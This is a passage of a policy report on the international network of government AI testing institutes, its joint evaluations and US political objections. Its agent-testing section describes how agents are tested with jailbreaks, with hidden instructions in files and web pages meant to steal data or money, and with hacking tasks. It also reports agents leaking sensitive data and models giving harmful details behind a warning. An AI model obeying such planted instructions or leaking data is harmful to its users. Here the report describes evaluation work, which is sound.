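On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and they were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. An exception was privacy, which the models protected less well in English than in some other languages.

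The AI judge's ratings differed from the human annotators' in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. The judge often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model suggested getting legal advice but also explained what the sample needed to contain. The AI judge approved the response because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

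A well-translated test may still not be valid in another country. Canadian annotators, who handled Cantonese, found a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model that reproduced it there would be doing nothing wrong. A central laboratory with excellent translators could easily miss this. Kenya, which has few resources but many Kiswahili speakers, can contribute as much as Britain to this kind of checking.

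The results are rough because Vij and colleagues analyzed only one run per language, and most languages had few annotators. They name the two models but do not reveal which results belong to which, so a Japanese company could not use the scores to choose between them.

### Agents

The Network published the results of its third joint testing exercise to coincide with the Vancouver meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the one on cyberattacks.

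For the first strand, the institutes built simulated tools and gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were ordinary requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

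One agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. These rates were far lower than in the multilingual exercise, but that exercise used different models and tasks. An agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task, so not every failure involved dangerous behaviour. In English, the agents could not complete about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

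A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. The Canadian team found that hidden malicious instructions often worked less well in Farsi than in English. It attributed this to the agents' trouble using the translated tools, and expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. A government that read only the pass rates might conclude that its Farsi-speaking citizens were better protected than English speakers.

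AI judges were less reliable here than with chat responses. One disagreed with the human annotators in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The annotators also disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it, and members had to discuss many such cases before scoring them.

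In the cyber strand, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open-weight models 119 tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. In these tasks, a model must find a hidden string of text by exploiting a weakness or breaking a code. All three institutes started with the same settings, then each varied some, such as the wording of the prompt, the available tools or the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is).

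Most of these changes had little effect, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more. A higher temperature reduced Model E's success rate but not Model F's. (The report's closing summary reverses the two, apparently by mistake.) Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no more successes, because Model E tended to repeat itself and Model F tended to give up. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for stronger models, and UK AISI's later experience with its cyber ranges supports the warning.

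Some of the tests were broken. One task's prompt referred to a file called "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. The models could have worked around these faults, so the scores probably understate what they could do. Several teams were reading the transcripts for different reasons, which may have helped them find these errors, though an institute working alone might have found them too.

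### How one model can score both 30 and 97 per cent

On Intercode, each model solved about half of the tasks in some of its ten attempts and failed them in others. The results therefore depend heavily on how an institute counts repeated attempts.

Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same hacking task, and the model succeeds in 30 per cent of single attempts. The first institute reports 30 per cent. The second gives the model ten attempts and counts the task as solved if at least one succeeds, a measure called pass@10. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so the second institute reports about 97 per cent.

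A model that succeeds with probability *p* in one attempt succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For the model in the example, this probability is 51 per cent with two attempts and 83 per cent with five.

Both institutes' figures are correct, and which is more useful depends on the threat. If an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, governments should consider the 97 per cent figure. If the first failure sets off an alarm and ends the attack, 30 per cent is a closer estimate of the risk. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is easy when a password opens an account, but hard when a model has proposed ten recipes for a toxin and only some work.

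This conversion does not work for an average over many tasks. A model with a 30 per cent chance of solving each task will reach 97 per cent on pass@10. A model that always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven also averages 30 per cent, but its pass@10 stays at 30 per cent. To compare their results, the two institutes would need to exchange the outcome of each attempt on each task.

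### What the members have agreed on

After San Diego, the members published eight points of consensus. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out:

- decide what an evaluation is for before designing it;
- describe the method fully enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose between testing a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, according to the purpose;
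- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- state the main findings in language that non-specialists understand;
- estimate the uncertainty and test under realistic conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures.

These practices are unlikely to be controversial, but the joint exercises suggest that even competent scientists do not always follow them unprompted. Three of the best-resourced institutes in the world obtained different scores on a school mathematics test because their software settings differed, and they found the reason only by sharing their code.

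Under these principles, both institutes in the example could publish their figures as long as they explained them. But the demand for a plain headline conflicts with the demand for a full explanation. A minister who reads "30 per cent" in one summary and "97 per cent" in another may never read the methods section that explains the difference.

In San Diego, the members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a risk model (a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm), what to test first when resources are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

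The Network's first full guidance document followed in Seoul. It addresses third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI for governments and businesses (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the document covers automated evaluations, which score a model's answers without a human judging each one. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to the same subject.

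The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) advises evaluators to first define their objective and choose suitable benchmarks. To make results comparable, they should then pay attention to the settings under which the model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. The pilot went wrong at this stage. The document also explains how to improve elicitation step by step, keep logs and find errors.

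Several members published their own answers to the questions left open in San Diego. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask which decision a test could change, and to start with quick tests to find out whether longer ones are worthwhile. Singapore recommends testing complete systems in realistic environments and judging how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. The Network has not adopted these recommendations as common guidance. It plans to work on agents next.

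Neither the San Diego list nor the main topics of the Seoul guidance include a threshold at which a capability becomes unacceptable. Governments would find it much harder to agree on a threshold than on good laboratory practice, because a threshold depends on how much risk they will accept and what they would do about it. The guidance also does not require mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's results.

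### The word "safety"

At San Diego, the members also dropped the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government said the new name reflects the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with AI. In its press release, the government emphasised that public trust will help people adopt the technology and create jobs, and it used the word "safety" only in the old name.

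The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Critics can read it as a concession to governments that see talk of safety as holding back the industry. Britain had dropped the word from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States followed in June. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objects that the British change also narrowed the institute's task by excluding bias, discrimination and wider social harms. A similar worry applies to the Network, because a body devoted to measurement may produce ever more precise numbers without asking whether what it measures is dangerous.

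The Network's earlier work gives the official explanation some support. The pilot, carried out a year before the renaming, focused on methods and explicitly did not aim to produce new safety findings. Members also kept working on safety under their own names. For instance, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested how agents leak sensitive data during ordinary use, without an attacker.

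The critics can point to a narrower agenda. At the San Francisco launch, members discussed synthetic content and risk assessment as well as testing, but the San Diego consensus covers only evaluations. It also leaves open whether an evaluation needs a theory of harm, whereas in 2024 UK AISI built its tests around the steps by which an ability could cause harm. This may be innocent, since a public benchmark can be useful without measuring a risk. The renaming seems to have changed little in the institutes' daily work, but it removed the clearest statement of that work's purpose.

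### Why secrets travel in pairs

Institutes share their most sensitive information through bilateral links. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security that dates from May 2024. In a statement published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they promised to share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two governments will also work on compatible security standards and hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the statement gives no budget or deadline.

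Britain and the United States reached an agreement in April 2024, and late that year their institutes jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both developers had agreed to give both governments access. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results together.

Two institutes can work together without sharing secrets. The Singaporean and Korean study of data leaks grew out of the Network's exercise on agents, in which members noticed that agents often mishandled sensitive data even without an attacker. The two institutes could study this problem without waiting for eight others to be available.

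Secrets tend to stay within pairs or small alliances because every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose an institute finds a way to extract instructions for a biological weapon from a model already on sale. It may want to warn a close ally that has vetted staff, secure computers and rules against passing the information on. Telling all ten members would increase the risk of a leak, and six of them (the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) are outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Developers are another obstacle, because a company that lends one government an unreleased model has not agreed to show it to nine others.

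Methods become more useful as more institutes adopt them, because each institute can compare its results with more of the others. Ten members would need 45 agreements to have one for every pair, so a common document saves a lot of negotiation. The joint exercises used public benchmarks and mostly open-weight models, which avoided most secrecy problems.

The Canadian institute applies a similar division to publication in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It favours being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold test data on weapons and cyberattacks, as well as details of jailbreaks, which could help criminals or end up in a model's training data.

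Because of this division, the exercises have shown how institutes can align their scores on school mathematics and public hacking puzzles, but not whether the institutes would agree about a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, which is one of the main things governments want to know. If Britain and Canada compared such tests through intelligence channels, Kenya and Japan would have to accept the conclusion without being able to check it.

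Close allies can lose access too, as the Trump administration's restrictions on foreign testers showed.

### Has the United States withdrawn?

Rost writes that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing commitments, and concludes that the Network increasingly coordinates in name only. Rost's only source for this is a statement by the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, about the renaming of the *British* institute. Official records are more mixed.

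The United States has not left the Network. The UK government listed it as a member in December 2025, and UK AISI did so again in its accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings. NIST, a US government agency, also announced the San Diego consensus on its website in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. None of these sources lists who attended the meetings, so they show that the United States is a member but not that it participates actively.

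The American institute helped lead the pilot joint testing exercise, but the reports on the second and third exercises do not list the United States as a participant. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), on the second exercise, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, on the third, name the same nine participants. The Japan AI Safety Institute says that ten countries took part, but the reports it links to name nine, so it may have been counting the Network's whole membership.

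The cooperation still used American work even without American testers. In the third exercise, the institutes ran Cybench with code that CAISI wrote. The Seoul guidance also builds on a NIST document.

The timing makes the reason for the American absence hard to judge. The first account of the second exercise, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), appeared on 10 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump took office. Much of the work had probably begun under his predecessor, so the absence may have had an ordinary cause, such as a lack of staff. For the third exercise, in July, a decision by the new administration is a more plausible explanation, but no official document confirms it.

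The United States remained a member of the Network and contributed to its guidance, but it is missing from both joint exercises published after the pilot. "Withdrawn" is too strong a word for this, because the mission statement never obliged anyone to join a test.

Rost's conclusion about the Network is also only partly right. The nine other participants completed the Network's largest exercise without the United States, so they could evidently coordinate among themselves. But they used models they could obtain without American help. To jointly test an unreleased model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, they would need the developer's consent and probably the US government's as well.

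## What are the American objections, and what have they changed?

American opposition to the Network dates from its first meeting. On 21 November 2024, while delegates were in San Francisco, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asked the attorney general to investigate one of the British institute's partners. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, and his six-page letter contained most of the objections that the Trump administration raised over the next two years. Other critics have since made nearly the opposite complaint, that the American institute has too little power and is too close to the president.

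### Foreign influence

Cruz argued in the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that European governments had spent years regulating American internet companies in Europe and were now starting to do so inside the United States. The EU had opened an office in San Francisco, and the British institute was about to open one. The institute and a British non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, were also hosting an invitation-only conference in the city, which would begin on the day the Network's meeting ended.

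Cruz's legal argument about the Centre was based on the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a government or organisation, to register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship. The Centre's staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington, commented on federal AI policy and spoken at a Senate forum, and Cruz wrote that the Centre had never registered. The law exempts academic work, but he pointed out that the exemption covers only people who do nothing but academic work. He asked for the Justice Department's records on the Centre by 12 December.

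The principle is sound, because registration lets the public know who is backing a piece of advice without stopping anyone from giving it. That matters if a foreign government wants to slow down American companies that compete with its own. Such a government could easily gain influence through a network of officials and friendly researchers, because the members can meet in private and present their conclusions as science.

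Cruz's evidence was weaker than his principle. Under the law, an agent acts at a foreign principal's request or under its control, or gets most of its money from one. Cruz showed that the Centre had its headquarters in Britain, mostly foreign directors, and research collaborations with the British institute, but he did not show that the British government directed its work. He also described the Centre as the foreign principal, but the duty to register falls on the agent. His argument might still apply to employees who lobbied in Washington on the Centre's behalf. The Senate Commerce Committee put the charge more cautiously in a press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, writing that "it does not appear" that the Centre had registered.

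Whether the Centre broke the law has little bearing on whether governments should compare their tests. Cruz connected the two by wrongly describing the British institute as Britain's AI regulator. The United States has also influenced the Network's other members, since the guidance that members published in Seoul in 2026 builds on a NIST document.

### Regulation by the back door

Cruz also complained that voluntary guidance works like regulation. His example was a draft NIST guide on how companies should manage the risk that people misuse powerful models. He expected it to become a regulatory framework in practice, and he noted that it cited the Centre several times.

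NIST guidelines are voluntary, but once one exists, a government department may require it in contracts, an insurer may ask about it, and a court may ask why a company that caused harm ignored it. Departing from the guideline can then hurt a company, even though no legislature has voted on it.

Small companies may find such costs hardest to bear. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the EU's data protection law leaves smaller firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents (transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

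The objection about small companies is weak when applied to an evaluation institute. The American institute's known agreements are with five large developers, and it will probably never contact a start-up with a modest model. The "frontier AI safety frameworks" on the agenda in San Francisco were mostly policies that developers write for themselves, although Cruz took them for a plan to regulate AI globally. His broader worry that guidance could become rules is reasonable, but it applies to almost any NIST standard.

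The Trump administration has since come closer to regulating AI without legislation than the institute Cruz criticised did. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, a long wait for a company that releases a new model every few months. The order also requires federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced systems, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

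The order encourages access but does not require it. In the same year, however, the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's, so companies may not feel free to refuse. Cruz's objection therefore fits American policy in 2026 better than the institute of 2024, which had no such threat behind its requests.

### "Safety" and censorship

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would get a new name and a new list of tasks. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* contains no example of such censorship.

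NIST's guidance on generative AI listed misinformation and hate speech among the risks developers should reduce. Cruz wrote that the federal cybersecurity agency had used the same concerns to justify censoring Americans during the 2020 election and the pandemic, and that the EU was using its technology laws to punish Elon Musk's platform X for not removing alleged misinformation. In Paris, Vance said that protecting a child from an online predator was different from preventing an adult from reading an opinion the government considers misinformation.

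This kind of censorship could happen without anyone ordering it. Suppose a government institute scored models on how often they repeat false claims. An official would have to write the list of false claims, and developers who wanted good relations with the government would train their models to score well. Millions of people would then get answers that match the official view without knowing what the model had left out, and there would be no law for a court to review. This could do harm even if officials meant well, because they can be wrong about what is false.

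The reply is that the institutes mostly test other things. Whether a model can break into a simulated company network does not depend on anyone's political opinions. In the Network's multilingual exercise, people did judge whether answers were acceptable, but on subjects such as privacy and crime. The objection applies more to NIST's general guidance, which did address misinformation, than to model testing.

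The American institute still has to judge content under its new name. Lutnick's list of tasks includes looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, which requires deciding what counts as such influence. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the day after the announcement, called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory". The secretary had promised both that security standards would no longer limit innovators and that the institute would make sure AI systems met such standards.

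### The people who do the testing

Another objection concerns the staff and their advisers. Cruz wrote of "technocrats and academics" who believe that AI poses severe risks. He observed that the Centre worked with the British institute and belonged to the American institute's consortium of outside organisations, and that the NIST draft cited its research. If he was right, researchers with similar views were advising governments, supplying the evidence, and helping to write the guidance based on it.

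This could distort an institute's work even if everyone there is honest. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned at AI companies or at non-profits that work closely with those companies. Researchers who expect a catastrophe will design tests for catastrophes and may read ambiguous results as alarming. Researchers who hope for a job at an AI company may avoid such tests and read ambiguous results as reassuring. An agency that hires from one small field can have both problems.

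But Cruz's description of the field was rather confused. He defined its concerns as disinformation, bias and environmental damage, and wrote that the Centre seemed to focus on left-wing social policy. Yet Rost criticises the British institute for dropping bias and wider social harms when it changed its name. By then, it was concentrating on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which worry people in both American parties.

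An institute can guard against shared bias by publishing its methods and results so people with other views can check them. UK AISI's preregistration serves the same purpose. The American institute gave up much of this protection when it stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026.

The 2025 reform made the institute's closeness to companies official. The Department of Commerce described the institute as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and collaborative research. An agency in this position has to keep the companies' goodwill while judging their products. Some critics told the Associated Press in November 2026 they feared the institute might alter or mute its findings out of deference to the industry.

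### The rejection of global governance

Vance began his Paris speech by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. His best-known line was that the future of AI will not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). He also said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

Vance still called for international regulatory regimes, but ones that foster AI instead of strangling it. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as saying that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

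The administration later took a harder line at the United Nations. In September 2025 its representative told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. According to the UN's summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he also called social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called 'existential risks'" ideological fixations. The United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

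Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the fullest argument at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He said that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that centralised control in the name of safety could become a tool of tyranny. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said could have provided decades of abundance if fear had not led countries to abandon it.

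One could also argue, though Kratsios did not, that a bad global rule is worse than a bad national one because it harms every country and leaves none for comparison. When a bad rule harms only one country, the others can see the damage and avoid the mistake.

But some dangers cross borders. A country's laws will not stop a criminal abroad from using an AI system to attack one of its hospitals. Axios (2025) warned that if AI disasters happen, the United States may have no part in the global agreements for dealing with them. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China sees governance through the UN as an opportunity to weaken American leadership in AI, and that the American retreat from international bodies makes this easier. Trump's own AI Action Plan aims to counter Chinese influence in such bodies, which is difficult to do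 from outside them.

The comparison with nuclear power can also support testing. Accidents did much to frighten the public away from nuclear energy, so an industry that fears overreaction has a reason to want someone to find its worst faults early. Kratsios himself named trust as one of two main limits on US adoption of AI, and said that earning it requires policies to safeguard the public interest.

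His objection hardly applies to the Network, which has no power over any country and makes no binding rules. A government can oppose a world regulator and still want its laboratories to measure the same thing in the same way. American policy has sometimes reflected this distinction. The United States stayed in the Network, and after refusing to join the Paris summit's statement, it signed the Delhi Declaration along with 91 countries and international organisations, according to the think tank Brookings. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, restated the opposition to global frameworks but saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards* (2026) reports that talks with allies about certain national security threats were continuing.

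The speeches may still have made American officials less likely to join foreign testing exercises. An official who wants to join one now has to explain how it differs from the global governance that the president rejects.

### Officials without instructions from Congress

Cruz's most serious objection concerned democracy. He wrote that the Biden administration was coordinating AI policy with Britain and the EU although Congress had never explicitly told it to. The administration had signed a memorandum with Britain in April 2024 on aligning their evaluation methods, but had not given Congress the text. In September it had signed an international treaty on AI, which it had not yet sent to the Senate for ratification.

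This is an argument about input legitimacy. Congress did not create the American institute, and the foreign officials who help develop shared methods answer to other electorates. An administration could even use such a network to bypass Congress, by agreeing abroad to something Congress might refuse and then presenting it at home as an international consensus.

Defenders can reply that Americans elect the president too, and that the commerce secretary answers to him. Government agencies often sign such memoranda with their foreign counterparts, and these are usually not binding. A treaty does not bind the United States until it is ratified, and this one was only eleven weeks old when Cruz complained. Congress also controls the institute's budget. Much of what the Network's members discuss is technical detail that legislatures leave to specialists, such as how a program should extract the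 final answer to a maths problem.

That reply is convincing for laboratory methods, but it would be much less convincing if the institutes began to decide together how much risk is acceptable, because that is a political choice. They have so far avoided setting such thresholds, and the democratic objection is one good reason not to start unless legislatures get a say.

The objection applies at least as strongly to the Trump administration. Cruz complained about one memorandum that Congress had not seen. In 2026 the administration withheld from the public both the terms of its agreements with AI companies and its framework for testing models.

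Congress could meet the objection by giving the institute a statutory basis, as Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would do. A committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, which suggests that members of both parties see government testing as legitimate when Congress authorises it. The bill was still before Congress in July. If it doesn't pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

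A statute would prevent a commerce secretary from rewriting the mandate in a press release. The administration could still dismiss a director, keep reports secret or ask to see findings before anyone else, unless the law restricted these actions. Congress would also have to vote on funding separately, because a law that authorises spending does not provide the money.

### Too weak, and too close to the White House

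By late 2026, many critics of the American institute wanted it to do more. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

According to the report's headline, staff are reporting to the White House, but the text establishes only that somebody asked them to. The report also doesn't show that anyone has changed a finding. Its account is plausible and comes from two people who knew of the conversations, but no document or named official confirms it.

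An informal channel could cause the institute to lose sociological legitimacy even if nobody abuses it. Formal reporting tends to leave letters and minutes that a congressional committee or a court can later demand, but if a White House adviser asks for a softer conclusion by telephone, outsiders may never find out. A company with a bad result may therefore suspect that a rival has better friends in the White House, and the public may distrust a good result for a company whose owner supports the president.

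Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, told the AP she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, said that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. British experience gives them some support. UK AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026, and in September it still published an unflattering evaluation of OpenAI's newest model. That is only a few months of evidence, but it suggests that an institute close to the centre of government can still publish critical findings.

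The complaint about weakness is easier to document. The AP puts the institute's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent firms to vet their safety practices, but the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit concerned with technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies are also hiring their own evaluators. One answer is that a public institute doesn't depend on the companies for its income, though that independence matters little if the institute doesn't publish its findings.

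Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, also described a technical gap. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way, so evaluators have to examine every step. There is still no standard process for testing agents in the real world. Developing one takes skilled staff, and the institute has been losing people.

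The two complaints are hard to satisfy together, because a bigger institute with more influence over releases would be more useful to a president who wanted to reward or punish a company. Critics who ask for the institute to have more money and power therefore have reason to ask for legal protection also.

### From the Safety Institute to CAISSI

The most visible effect of the early objections came in June 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce gave it six tasks. It was to help industry with voluntary standards, test models for national security risks, assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation. It was also to look for hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and to coordinate evaluations with the defence department, the intelligence agencies and other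 parts of the government. Its duties abroad included helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

The mandate kept the core of the institute's work, and CAISI stayed inside NIST. CAISI's tasks do not include misinformation, bias or other social harms. The instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" favours dangers that a test can show today over speculative ones, such as a future loss of human control.

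The mandate also changed the institute's role abroad. In November 2024, it was the first chair of a network for developing shared methods. Seven months later, its official duties abroad were to resist foreign regulation and help win a contest over standards. The institute can still take part in technical work, but its partners have to wonder whether its proposals reflect good measurement or the interests of American companies.

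In April 2026, the government hired a new director for the institute and dismissed him within days, according to the Associated Press. His successor resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has run the institute as acting director in addition to his main job. These events show that the institute's status as what the AP calls an independent division of the Commerce Department gives it little protection. A permanent director who expected to stay could at least argue with the White House over a finding.

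The institute stopped publishing its assessments in June, and members of Congress began asking why in August. One possible reason is the executive order of 2 June, which gave security agencies a larger role in overseeing advanced AI and may have moved the work out of public view. Another is that the institute was short of staff. The vacant directorship is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the second director had probably not yet left when publication stopped. These facts do not establish who made the decision.

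Unlike the 2025 change, the second renaming seems to have come more from the government's new vocabulary than from any objection to the institute. On 29 September 2026, the day AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, Trump issued an executive order that declared "a new era of Super Intelligence". RedState, a conservative news site that supports the president, reproduces the opening of the order in *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Researchers usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but the administration uses it for AI in general. NIST titled its general page on artificial intelligence "Super intelligence", and by early November the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

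On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It will also manage the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Its four leaders, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

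Trump's post, reprinted in full in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), does not mention model testing, and none of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. The government's only specialised civilian testing body therefore has no obvious place in the group coordinating AI policy. Toh told the AP that the appointments of Clayton and Michael show an effort to treat model safety as a national security issue, which calls for executive discretion and secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights into the background. Ferguson's membership fits this reading less well, because consumer protection is one of his agency's main tasks. The AP does not name the White House office that was to receive the institute's informal reports, so there is no evidence that it was the Super Intelligence Force.

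### Why did the testing survive?

The administration kept the institute's testing and later added to it, although it had attacked AI safety as a pretext for censorship and could easily have closed the institute. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credited the survival of the institute's core mission under a new name to bipartisan backing from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. His group had reason to present the outcome as a success, but the unanimous committee vote a year later and OpenAI's request for more support for the institute are consistent with his account.

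It also helped that Cruz, Lutnick, Vance and Kratsios attacked foreign regulators, speech rules, speculative fears and global bureaucracy. None of them objected to the American government finding out whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a chemical weapon. Lutnick could therefore drop "safety" from the name, remove what his side disliked and keep the laboratory.

Rivalry with China gave the administration another use for it. Two of its six 2025 tasks concern adversaries' AI systems, and a government that wants the world to buy American AI benefits from technical reports on the flaws of Chinese models.

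Industry support and competition with China, both already present in June 2025, are better explanations for that month's decision than alarm about new models. Alarm cannot explain the decision, which came ten months before UK AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview. It probably helps to explain what followed in 2026, when the institute signed agreements with three more companies and Trump asked developers for early access to their models.

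By November 2026, however, the institute had lost its permanent director and stopped publishing its assessments, and it was absent from the Network's later testing exercises. Through the remaining testing, the government learns about dangerous capabilities and developers receive private reports of flaws in their systems. The public and foreign governments lost the most, and they had the least influence over the decision. Congress has more influence and could use H.R. 9363 to require regular publication, except for findings that would help an attacker.

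## What objections are raised in the other member countries?

Senator Cruz feared that an evaluation institute would turn into a regulator that nobody had voted for. British parliamentary committees have nearly the opposite worry, that UK AISI's legal powers are too weak. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament, and three years later it still had no legal right to see a model. The EU's AI Office can demand information and fine companies, so the argument in the EU is about how it uses those powers. In Australia, the debate focused on a breach of government websites that might never have come to light if the company responsible had not reported it.

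### A British institute without a law

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards against the risks of frontier AI. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, so the criticism does not come only from the opposition. The MPs call UK AISI's work invaluable but point out how much a voluntary system leaves to the companies. A developer can launch a model without showing it to the institute first, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing if the institute thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees.

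If UK AISI found a way around a model's safeguards a week before launch and the developer considered the remaining risk tolerable, UK AISI could warn ministers, but no British regulator would have the power to delay the release. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models. But companies apply different safety thresholds, and each decides for itself whether its models meet them.

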